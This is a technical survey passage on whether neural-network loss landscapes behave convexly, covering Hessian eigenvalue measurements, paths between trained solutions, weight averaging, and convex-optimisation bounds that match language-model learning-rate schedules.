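### Deeper networks and recent extensions

Extra outputs change the analysis little. With c outputs, a width of nc + 1 guarantees a path to the optimum. Extra layers are harder to handle because the activation patterns of the second hidden layer depend on the first layer. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a convex program for certain three-layer convolutional networks, but the program has separate variables for every combination of first-layer and second-layer patterns.

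Other results for deeper networks cover parallel architectures, which sum the outputs of many separate subnetworks. Kim and colleagues prove that in optimal parallel networks with three layers of weights, the first-layer weights can point in only finitely many directions. They don't derive critical widths for ordinary deep networks, which aren't split into subnetworks.

Some recent papers change the convex program. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of patterns. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) adapts the program to a penalty on how sharply the output can change with the input. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives an exact convex form for linear networks, but the resulting problem belongs to a class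 of convex problems that are NP-hard in general.

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to AdamW and Muon, two methods used to train large models. With weight decay, these methods limit the size of the weights in different ways when they converge. The networks that fit the data exactly and stay within Muon's limit form a connected set once the width reaches 4P. This width is 24 neurons for the three-point example, but up to 2 × 10²² for 1,000 examples of rank 10. In a small network that Zhang and colleagues constructed, AdamW and Muon reached separate sets of zero-loss solutions, and every path between the two sets crossed a barrier.

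## Measurements on real networks: curvature, slices and paths between solutions

The exact convex program applies to networks with one hidden layer, and most networks in use are deeper. For these, researchers have to measure the landscape. They estimate the curvature at one setting of the weights, plot the loss along a line or across a plane, or search for low-loss paths between trained networks. All these methods sample a tiny part of a space that often has millions of dimensions, and some can make a non-convex landscape look convex.

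### Hessian eigenvalues

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so the first studies of its eigenvalues used small networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that most eigenvalues form a bulk near zero, with a few outliers. Adding weights only rescaled the bulk, and changing the data affected only the outliers. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports that the number of outliers in these early experiments often equalled the number of classes, but the networks had only thousands of weights.

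The cluster of eigenvalues near zero, which also appeared in the jamming experiments, doesn't fit the p-spin model's semicircular distribution. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) describes measurements that traced the outliers to the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian and most of the bulk to the part weighted by the training errors.

For larger networks, researchers avoid writing out the Hessian. Instead, they multiply it by vectors, which takes about as much computation as two gradient calculations per vector, and use the Lanczos method to approximate the distribution of eigenvalues from a series of these products. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) describes such estimates for networks with more than ten million weights. Baskerville reports that outliers appear in almost every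 sensibly trained network, though they are fewer and smaller, or absent, at the start of training.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 150 million weights on three billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and used 1,200 Hessian–vector products for each spectrum. At two of their three batch sizes, a group of large eigenvalues stood apart from a long tail, and the size of this group was roughly equal to the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token, so this matches the older finding about classes.

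The transformer's Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, and their size relative to the positive ones depends on how we scale the weights. Adam takes larger steps for weights whose gradients are usually small, which is equivalent to rescaling the weights. After this rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that some neurons there are almost always off. Such neurons have tiny gradients, so Adam's rescaling magnifies any curvature in their weights.

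Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. This is weak evidence about the landscape that training descends, because they used only ten Lanczos steps and sequences of 64 tokens. They also don't know how OpenAI trained the model, so its weights may not be near a minimum of the loss they measured. They call their plot "only indicative".

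Granziol and Juarev's tests on smaller models show how measurement error can make a network's Hessian spectrum look like that of a spin glass. They approximated each Hessian–vector product from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, clear outlying eigenvalues appeared when the two points were a suitable distance apart. When the points were much too close together or too far apart, the outliers vanished and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

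### Curvature along the path of training

A convex loss never curves downwards in any direction, but training follows only one direction at a time. Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, measured the curvature along the gradient while training convolutional networks with weight decay. On average, the curvature on MNIST was positive for the last 80% of the fall in the loss. It was positive throughout training in all 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and in 19 of 20 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

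Positive curvature along the gradient is a much weaker property than convexity, because the gradient usually points partly along the steepest directions. Suppose the large eigenvalues are +10 and the negative ones are −0.001. The curvature along the gradient is then positive if more than 0.01% of the gradient's squared length lies in the steep directions.

Milne also proved a form of convexity for ReLU networks with squared error and weight decay. As long as no neuron switches on or off and the weights stay bounded, the negative curvature is at most proportional to the square root of the training error. Weight decay of strength λ adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so once the error is low enough, the loss is strictly convex within each region where the activation pattern is fixed.

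Milne met this condition for 87% of the fall in the loss, on average, in a toy problem with two hidden neurons, the target x/4 for x between −1 and 1, and λ = 0.4. But weight decay that strong drives all the weights to zero, because a neuron whose two weights have a product of size p can lower the error by at most about 0.04p but adds at least 0.4p to the penalty. For larger networks, Milne found the condition hard to meet without hurting test performance.

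Meterez and colleagues tested how far a convex approximation holds as the weights move. They saved their transformer's weights after every tenth of training and continued from each saved point with two simplified losses. The first replaced the network with its linear model around the saved weights, and the second also replaced the cross-entropy with a quadratic. Both are convex because they leave out the part of the Hessian that can be negative. For a batch size of 64, the table shows the share of the training run over which each one predicted the true fall in the loss to within 10%. Each test stopped after 10% of the run.

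| Training completed at the saved point | Linear model of the network | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.4% |

A convex approximation fails almost at once early in training, but later it describes the transformer's descent over a substantial stretch, and negative curvature has little effect. Part of this improvement may come from the learning rate, which fell to a tenth of its peak by the end, so the weights moved less. In the linearised regime of very wide networks, by contrast, a single linear model around the random starting weights describes the whole run.

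### Lines and planar slices

In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights, and found that the loss usually fell steadily. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, review this and later work, most of it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that other researchers could systematically prevent this steady fall by changing the optimiser and the learning rate.

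A convex loss can't rise along a straight line towards its minimum, but a loss that only falls along such a line isn't necessarily convex. In the one-neuron example, the loss falls all the way along the line from (1, 0) to the solution near (1.27, 0.79), and its graph along that line is convex, although the full landscape is not.

Li and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices, plotting the loss over a plane through the trained weights in two random directions. Such a slice can hide almost all of the negative curvature. The curvature along a direction v of length 1 is

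Σᵢ λᵢ(v·uᵢ)²,

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and the uᵢ its eigenvectors. For a random direction among N weights, each squared term averages 1/N, so the average curvature is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by N.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of +10, 100,000 of −0.001 and zeros otherwise. The eigenvalues add up to 1,000 − 100 = 900, so the average curvature is +0.0009. The curvature typically varies by only about 0.00014 from one random direction to another, and the chance of picking a direction that curves downwards is less than one in 10³⁰. A plane through two random directions therefore looks like a bowl. Yet if this point is critical, it is a saddle of index 100,000. A slice along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues would show the downward curvature.

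Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard studied networks that learn to satisfy a physical equation instead of fitting data. On two test problems, the landscapes appeared smooth and convex near the solution. Their methods included Hessian eigenvalues and random slices, but random slices can also look convex at a saddle.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, adapted local entropy, a quantity from spin-glass theory. At each distance from a trained network, they average e^(−100L) over all directions, where L is the loss, then take the logarithm and divide by the number of weights. A direction with a loss of 0.01 counts about 10²¹ times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, so the result reflects how many low-loss directions exist at that distance, even if a random slice would miss them.

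They trained networks with 2,545 weights on 512 points in a plane, each with one of two labels. They swapped labels to vary the data from large single-label areas to a thorough mixture, keeping the number of points with each label fixed. The more mixed the labels were, the more the local entropy fell near the trained network. Farther from the network, the entropy changed slowly and at nearly the same rate for all the datasets. Reduced MNIST images showed the same trend, and randomising their labels strengthened it.

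The arrangement of the labels therefore affects the landscape even when the network and the number of examples stay the same. The original spin-glass model can't represent this, since its energy doesn't depend on the targets. The Hessian at the trained weights doesn't fully capture it either, because the entropy falls fastest over a range of distances away from those weights. But Bae and Jeong used only small networks and didn't examine the effect of width.

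### Curved paths between solutions

Mode connectivity is the existence of a low-loss path between two trained networks. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found that a simple curved path with low loss could often connect the two. Garipov et al. put a bend in the straight line between the networks and trained the position of the bend to lower the average loss along the path.

The one-neuron example shows why a single bend can be enough to keep the loss low between two solutions. On the straight line between (2, ½) and (½, 2), the loss reaches 0.158. A quadratic curve between the same solutions, with control point (0.75, 0.75), passes through (1, 1), and its loss stays below 0.0002.

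Finding a low-loss path between two networks shows that they are connected, at least up to the spacing of the points tested, but a failed search is inconclusive because a more flexible path might succeed. Theorems on connected sublevel sets guarantee a path in very wide networks, but most of them require much wider networks than those used in practice.

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, searched for curved paths among thousands of trained networks. Their main experiments varied the width and batch size of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each combination. They also tested other image classifiers and transformers that translate German into English. Barriers could appear when networks were small or when many labels were wrong, and solutions were better connected in wider networks. These results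 fit the evidence from ageing and jamming, where networks that were too small for their data behaved most like glasses.

The training method also matters. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared stochastic gradient descent with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients and here used the full training set at every step. They trained four small networks on MNIST, each from 75 random starts per method, and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They searched for paths between 300 random pairs, modelling each path as a straight line plus ten adjustable sine waves.

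The highest loss on the path was generally lower between solutions from stochastic gradient descent than between solutions from L-BFGS. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses, so the loss at the endpoints can't explain the higher peaks between its solutions. But its solutions were further apart, and paths of limited flexibility may have higher peaks over longer distances. The two methods differ in both their noise and their use of curvature, so the experiment can't separate those effects.

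### Straight paths after a shared start

Straight low-loss paths are closer to what convexity would imply. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, traces the first examples to Nagarajan and Kolter in 2019, who trained pairs of small networks from the same random weights with the data in different orders. Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that pairs of larger image classifiers first had to share a short period of training. When they trained two copies separately from that point, the loss stayed low on the straight line between the resulting networks.

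Yunis cites similar findings for networks that start from the same pretrained weights and for transformers on language tasks. The property is also useful in practice, since averaging the weights of several such networks can give a network that performs better than any of them.

Yunis extended the test from pairs of networks to larger groups, in experiments first published in 2022. The networks included small convolutional networks and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a network that fits a continuous signal. Yunis split each run into many copies and measured the training loss at random weighted averages of their final weights. These averages lie in the convex hull of the final weights, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

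If the split came late enough, almost every sampled point in the hull had a lower loss than the nearest trained copy. The split could still be early in training, often before the loss had halved. Random steps of the same kind away from the copies almost always raised the loss. The copies were about as far from one another as from the point where they split, so the hull isn't a tiny neighbourhood in which any smooth loss would look simple.

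This is the best direct evidence that training ends in a region that behaves as if it were convex. A convex valley would also explain why the averages do better than the copies. Noise from small batches leaves each copy slightly up the side of the valley, in a different direction from the others. In a quadratic valley, averaging ten independent copies would remove about nine tenths of the excess loss.

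But the loss can be low throughout the hull without being convex there, and random samples can miss small bumps. The hull also covers little of the landscape. For one network, Yunis used about 300 copies, which span at most 299 of tens of thousands of dimensions. Noise alone would spread the copies somewhat in every dimension they span.

Simple measures of convexity did not rise at the point after which splitting produces a hull, although Yunis expected them to. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue was almost always negative throughout training, though small in magnitude compared with the largest. Yunis also compared pairs of steps that different batches would produce from the same weights. The loss along the line between the two resulting points was nearly always convex, from the start of training.

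These measures may be too local. A line between two possible next steps is very short compared with the hull, and batch noise tends to lie in the steep directions, where the curvature is positive. Yunis suggests two other explanations, that the measurements were too sparse or that training is more convex than expected from the start.

Another possibility is that the network stays close to a linear model after the split, which would make the loss nearly convex over the whole hull. The results of Meterez and colleagues make this plausible for late splits but doubtful for early ones, because linear models of their transformer failed almost immediately when taken early in training. The comparison is loose, since the networks and tasks were different.

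Yunis's own explanation concerns the top singular vectors of each weight matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches most, which settle early in training. In later experiments, copies that could be joined by a straight low-loss path also shared these directions. Copies that didn't share early training had neither property, even when they saw the later data in the same order. This correlation doesn't establish which property causes the other.

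### Matching neurons by permutation

Two networks trained from different random weights usually have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, and all of them give the same output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

Two copies of the network f = ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂), with target 1, can have the same neurons, (2, ½) and (½, 2), in opposite orders. Averaging their weights turns both neurons into (1.25, 1.25), which gives a loss of 0.158. Reordering the second copy to match the first before averaging makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

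Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most such barriers arise because the networks order their neurons differently, so reordering the neurons would bring separately trained networks into the same low-loss region. Yunis reports that Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this for wide networks in 2022, but that it failed for ResNets of standard width. Benzing and colleagues found the same failure around that time.

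The mean-field limit suggests why width helps. Two very wide networks trained on the same task should have nearly the same distribution of neurons, so most neurons in one have a close counterpart in the other. Once reordering has matched these neurons, each moves only a short way along the line between the networks. In a narrow network, some neurons may have no close counterpart to match.

Yunis also doubts that ordering is the whole explanation, because networks in different hulls have few correct predictions in common. However, the comparison counts only the examples that every network gets right, and that number shrinks as more networks are included. If 50 networks each made independent errors on 5% of the examples, all 50 would be right on only about 8%. The failure on standard ResNets is stronger evidence against the conjecture at practical widths. These matching results come from image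 classifiers, so they don't show whether reordering removes the barriers between separately trained transformers.

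## Convex theory and the training curves of large models

Researchers record the loss during every training run, so they can compare loss curves with theory even when a model is too large for them to measure its landscape in detail. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of language models closely resemble a worst-case bound for convex problems.

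The resemblance appears when the learning rate, or step size η, changes during training. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises it over a short period at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. Under WSD, the loss falls slowly while the rate is constant, drops sharply once the cooldown starts and ends about as low as under the cosine schedule.

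Schaipp and colleagues compared the training curves of a Llama-style language model with 210 million weights, trained with AdamW, with a bound that Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023. The bound covers stochastic gradient descent on any convex loss, including non-smooth ones such as |x|, whose slope jumps at zero. They set the bound's two constants to 1, so they compared shapes rather than values. The bound showed the same drop during the cooldown and nearly equal final values for the cosine and WSD schedules. It also correctly predicted that the best peak learning rate is about twice as high for cosine as for WSD.

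They then used the bound to choose learning rates. When they extended runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, they cut the rate for the extra steps to 52.5% or 37.5% of its old value, as calculated from the theory. This lowered the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. The gain is small, but achieving it by training longer would have taken 6% to 7% more steps.

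### The bound

The simplest bound of this kind is for a constant learning rate. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) set out the argument in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*. Let w* be a minimum of a convex loss L, and let D be the distance from the starting weights to w*. Let G² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the batch gradient g. After a step of size η, the squared distance to w* is

‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η g·(w − w*) + η²‖g‖².

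On average g equals ∇L(w), and convexity guarantees that

∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ L(w) − L(w*).

Each step therefore reduces the squared distance, on average, by at least 2η(L(w) − L(w*)) − η²G². The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so these reductions add up to at most D² over T steps. Dividing by 2ηT gives

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2Tη) + ηG²/2.

If we average all the weights visited, convexity ensures that the loss at that average is no higher than the average loss, so the same bound applies.

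The term D²/(2Tη) reflects the distance training has to cover, and it shrinks with more or larger steps. The term ηG²/2 is the extra loss from overshooting. On the loss G|x|, for example, descent ends up stepping back and forth across the minimum in steps of length ηG, and its average loss stays at exactly ηG²/2 no matter how many more steps of that size it takes.

The bound is lowest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG/√T. With D = 10, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best learning rate is 0.1 and the excess loss is at most 0.1. Doubling or halving the rate raises the bound to 0.125. Training four times as long at half the original rate lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.05.

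Schaipp and colleagues found that a bound for the last weights alone looks like real loss curves, while bounds of this averaged kind don't. The last-weights bound has the same distance term, but each step adds its own overshooting term, proportional to its squared learning rate divided by the sum of all later rates. An early step adds little because later steps have had time to correct it, while the most recent steps add the most. A cooldown makes these recent steps small, so the bound drops.

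This table gives the last-weights bound for the same D, G and T, calculated from the formulas in the two papers:

| Schedule | Best peak rate | Bound on final excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| WSD, cooldown in the last 20% | 0.051 | 0.22 |
| cosine | 0.097 | 0.21 |
| linear decay from the start | 0.100 | 0.20 |

In the WSD run, the bound is 0.39 when the cooldown begins at step 8,000. Another 2,000 steps at the full learning rate would lower it only to 0.37, but the cooldown lowers it to 0.22.

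### Fits to real training runs

Bu, Xu and Mao tested whether the last-weights formula also fits real losses numerically, replacing D, G and the lowest loss with three constants fitted to the data. They trained ResNet18 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, and the language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights, with AdamW and a version of Muon. They ran each combination of model and optimizer with four learning-rate schedules: linear, cosine, WSD and a cyclic one in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls.

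The predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95). That is easy to achieve when the loss only falls, because many decreasing curves would fit. The formula also followed the loss up and down in the cyclic runs, which are a harder test.

The theory predicts that the final loss is linear in 1/√T if the peak learning rate is also proportional to 1/√T. Bu, Xu and Mao trained GPT-2 models with 100 million weights for between 100 and 500,000 steps. Beyond about 2,500 steps, the losses lay close to a straight line, which they could extrapolate to runs about 80 times as long. When they used the best rate for this model, scaled as 1/√T, to train models with one billion and seven billion weights, up to 70 times its size, the losses also followed straight lines. In their law, however, the slope and intercept depend on model size, so the small model can be used to set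 the large model's learning rate but not to predict the large model's loss.

In *Universal scaling law*, a follow-up from November 2026 at a much larger scale, Bu, Han and colleagues take the shape of the loss curve from convex theory and its final height from an empirical power law. They forecast the loss curve of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights, using smaller models and three MAI-Base-2 checkpoints from the first 23% of training. The average error on the remaining checkpoints was 0.34%. This accuracy is only partly a success for convex theory, because Microsoft had fitted the power law for the final loss and the theory doesn't supply its exponent.

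*ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that needs no decaying schedule. In a model with two billion weights, the loss closely followed a 1/√t curve over the last three quarters of training.

### From a good fit to convexity

Bu, Han and colleagues call deep learning "convex-like" based on such results, but the fits are weaker evidence for this than they look. In the theorem, D is a distance and G limits the length of the gradient, so both could be measured and the bound checked. Bu, Xu and Mao explicitly drop these definitions when they fit the constants. They have to, because the theorem doesn't cover AdamW or Muon even on a convex loss.

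Convexity also guarantees only that the loss will stay below the bound, and the loss can fall faster. On the convex loss ½x², gradient descent without noise converges exponentially, far faster than 1/√T. A random-feature model, which keeps its random features fixed and trains only the output weights, also has a convex loss. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that its excess loss falls as a power of T that depends on the data. With the best constant learning rate, the power is (a − 1)/(a − 1 + b), where a and b describe how quickly the data's spectra decay. For a = 3 and b = 1, this is ⅔, compared with ½ in the bound.

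The best learning rate doesn't always follow the theory either. Bu, Xu and Mao list earlier language-model studies that estimated how this rate shrinks with training length T. Their exponents for T ranged from 0.125 to 0.70, while the convex bound gives 0.5.

Something besides convexity must therefore make the curves resemble the bound. Schaipp and colleagues point to gradients that don't shrink to zero, because the sharp drop in the bound was clear only when they assumed this. Noise from small batches can keep gradients from shrinking to zero whether or not the landscape is convex. Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why convex theory matches the curves so well.

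### The inequality along the path

The proof uses convexity only to get the inequality ∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ L(w) − L(w*), and only at the weights that training visits. The last-weights bound needs a similar inequality between pairs of points on the path. A non-convex loss can satisfy the first inequality. In the one-neuron example with loss ½(ab − 1)², gradient descent from (1, 0) ends near (1.27, 0.79), and the inequality holds at every point on the path. At the start, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.5.

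Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) tested this inequality in real training runs in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*. They used the final weights of an earlier run as w*, summed each side over the entire later run, and divided the left total by the right. If the ratio is at least 1, the standard proof works. If it is between 0 and 1, the proof still works but gives a weaker bound, ten times weaker for a ratio of 0.1.

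For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the standard proof applied with AdamW, and the ratio stayed above 0.5 with stochastic gradient descent. For the language model BERT, the ratio was above 0.1. For GPT-2, it was negative with both methods, so the downhill direction led, on balance, away from the reference weights. ResNet18 on ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity.

Bu, Xu and Mao obtained their close fits to whole loss curves in the same settings, ResNet18 on ImageNet and GPT-2, so the formula can apparently fit where the inequality behind its proof fails. This isn't conclusive, because the proof needs only one suitable w*, and there may be a better choice than the end point of an earlier run.

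When Tran and colleagues compared each point in training with the one before it, the convexity inequality did hold on average for GPT-2 and CIFAR-10, but not for ImageNet. These comparisons, like Yunis's similar measurements, cover only short distances, so they provide little evidence about convexity over the whole distance to the final weights.

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *No Wrong Turns*. They trained each network twice in exactly the same way, so that during the second run they knew where it would end. The downhill direction on each batch almost always pointed at least slightly towards that end point. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to the end point was never negative and mostly lay between 0.0075 and 0.02, where 1 would mean pointing straight at the end point. For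 a small transformer, it was above 0.05 after the second pass through the data.

This is a weaker property than the inequality, which also requires the gradient to be long enough. The choice of end point also favours a positive result, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues recognise, because every step helps to determine where the run ends. Even a random walk in a high-dimensional space would give a positive cosine, typically about 0.01 between its next step and the direction to its end point when 10,000 steps remain. But its cosine would rise steadily as the end approached, whereas on CIFAR-10 the cosine was roughly stable after the first pass through the data.

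*Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) theoretically analyzes the curvature along the training path of networks with ReLU-like activations that start from weights near zero. It finds that the most negative Hessian eigenvalue is much closer to zero along the path of gradient descent with small steps than at arbitrary points, and calls such paths "roughly convex".

### Rivers and noise

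In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) had already proposed another explanation for the drop. They picture the landscape as a deep valley with a river along its floor. The river runs in the flattest direction, and the loss rises steeply in all others. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides but move quickly downstream. During the cooldown, the bouncing shrinks, the weights settle near the river, and the loss drops to reflect the progress they have already made downstream.

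Wen and colleagues checked this picture by plotting the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a language model. The loss dipped in the middle between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would between points on opposite hillsides, but fell steadily between two from the cooldown.

The valley doesn't have to be convex, since the river can bend and its bed can curve slightly downwards, but a convex trough would produce the same observations. Schaipp and colleagues saw the sudden drop even in a convex problem with only two weights, so we can't use the drop to determine whether a language model's landscape is convex. The river picture also has only one flat direction, while measured Hessians have a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero.

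In both accounts, the drop comes from large steps that keep the weights bouncing, much as at the edge of stability. Tran and colleagues found independent evidence of this. In almost all their deep-learning experiments, moving further in the direction of the last step would on average have raised the loss on the next batch.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) predicts loss curves from gradient noise. It starts from a run with a constant learning rate and estimates how much the loss will change when a lower rate reduces the effect of the noise. In image experiments, a single fitted constant worked across schedules, model sizes and training lengths, so the curve can be predicted well without fitting the convex bound.

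### Whether width is the cause

If large models do train as though their loss were convex, their width might be the reason. But most of the guarantees for wide networks assume more weights than training constraints, and language models usually have fewer. The model has to predict every token of its training text, so each token adds at least one constraint. Schaipp and colleagues' smaller model has 124 million weights and was trained on five billion tokens in 50,000 steps, about 40 tokens per weight. MAI-Base-2 was trained on 50 trillion tokens, some of them repeats, or about 18 per weight.

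These models are therefore not over-parameterised in the sense of having more weights than constraints, so proofs that need a tangent kernel with a positive smallest eigenvalue don't apply to them. They also can't bring the loss to zero, because the same words can have different continuations.

It is harder to say whether large models are over-parameterised in the teacher–student sense, because nobody knows how many neurons it takes to model ordinary text. But small language models evidently have too few. Bu, Xu and Mao fitted their line to published losses of the Chinchilla language models, and the predicted loss after unlimited training fell from 2.83 for a model with 74 million weights to 2.05 for one with 12.6 billion.

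Wider models might still follow the convex formula more closely for other reasons. The mean-field loss is convex in the distribution of neurons however much data there is, and a wide network can have low curvature near its starting weights even when it can't fit every example. The Chinchilla fits don't show this pattern. R² was 0.991 for the smallest model and 0.988 for one with 9.3 billion weights, though the second figure is based on only four runs.

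Bu, Han and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth from 32 to 320 in models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. After rescaling, the loss curves still overlapped. Overall size may matter more, since they recommend at least two billion weights when training on 20 tokens per weight. Widening a network while keeping its depth and data fixed would test the effect of width more directly, but none of these experiments did so.
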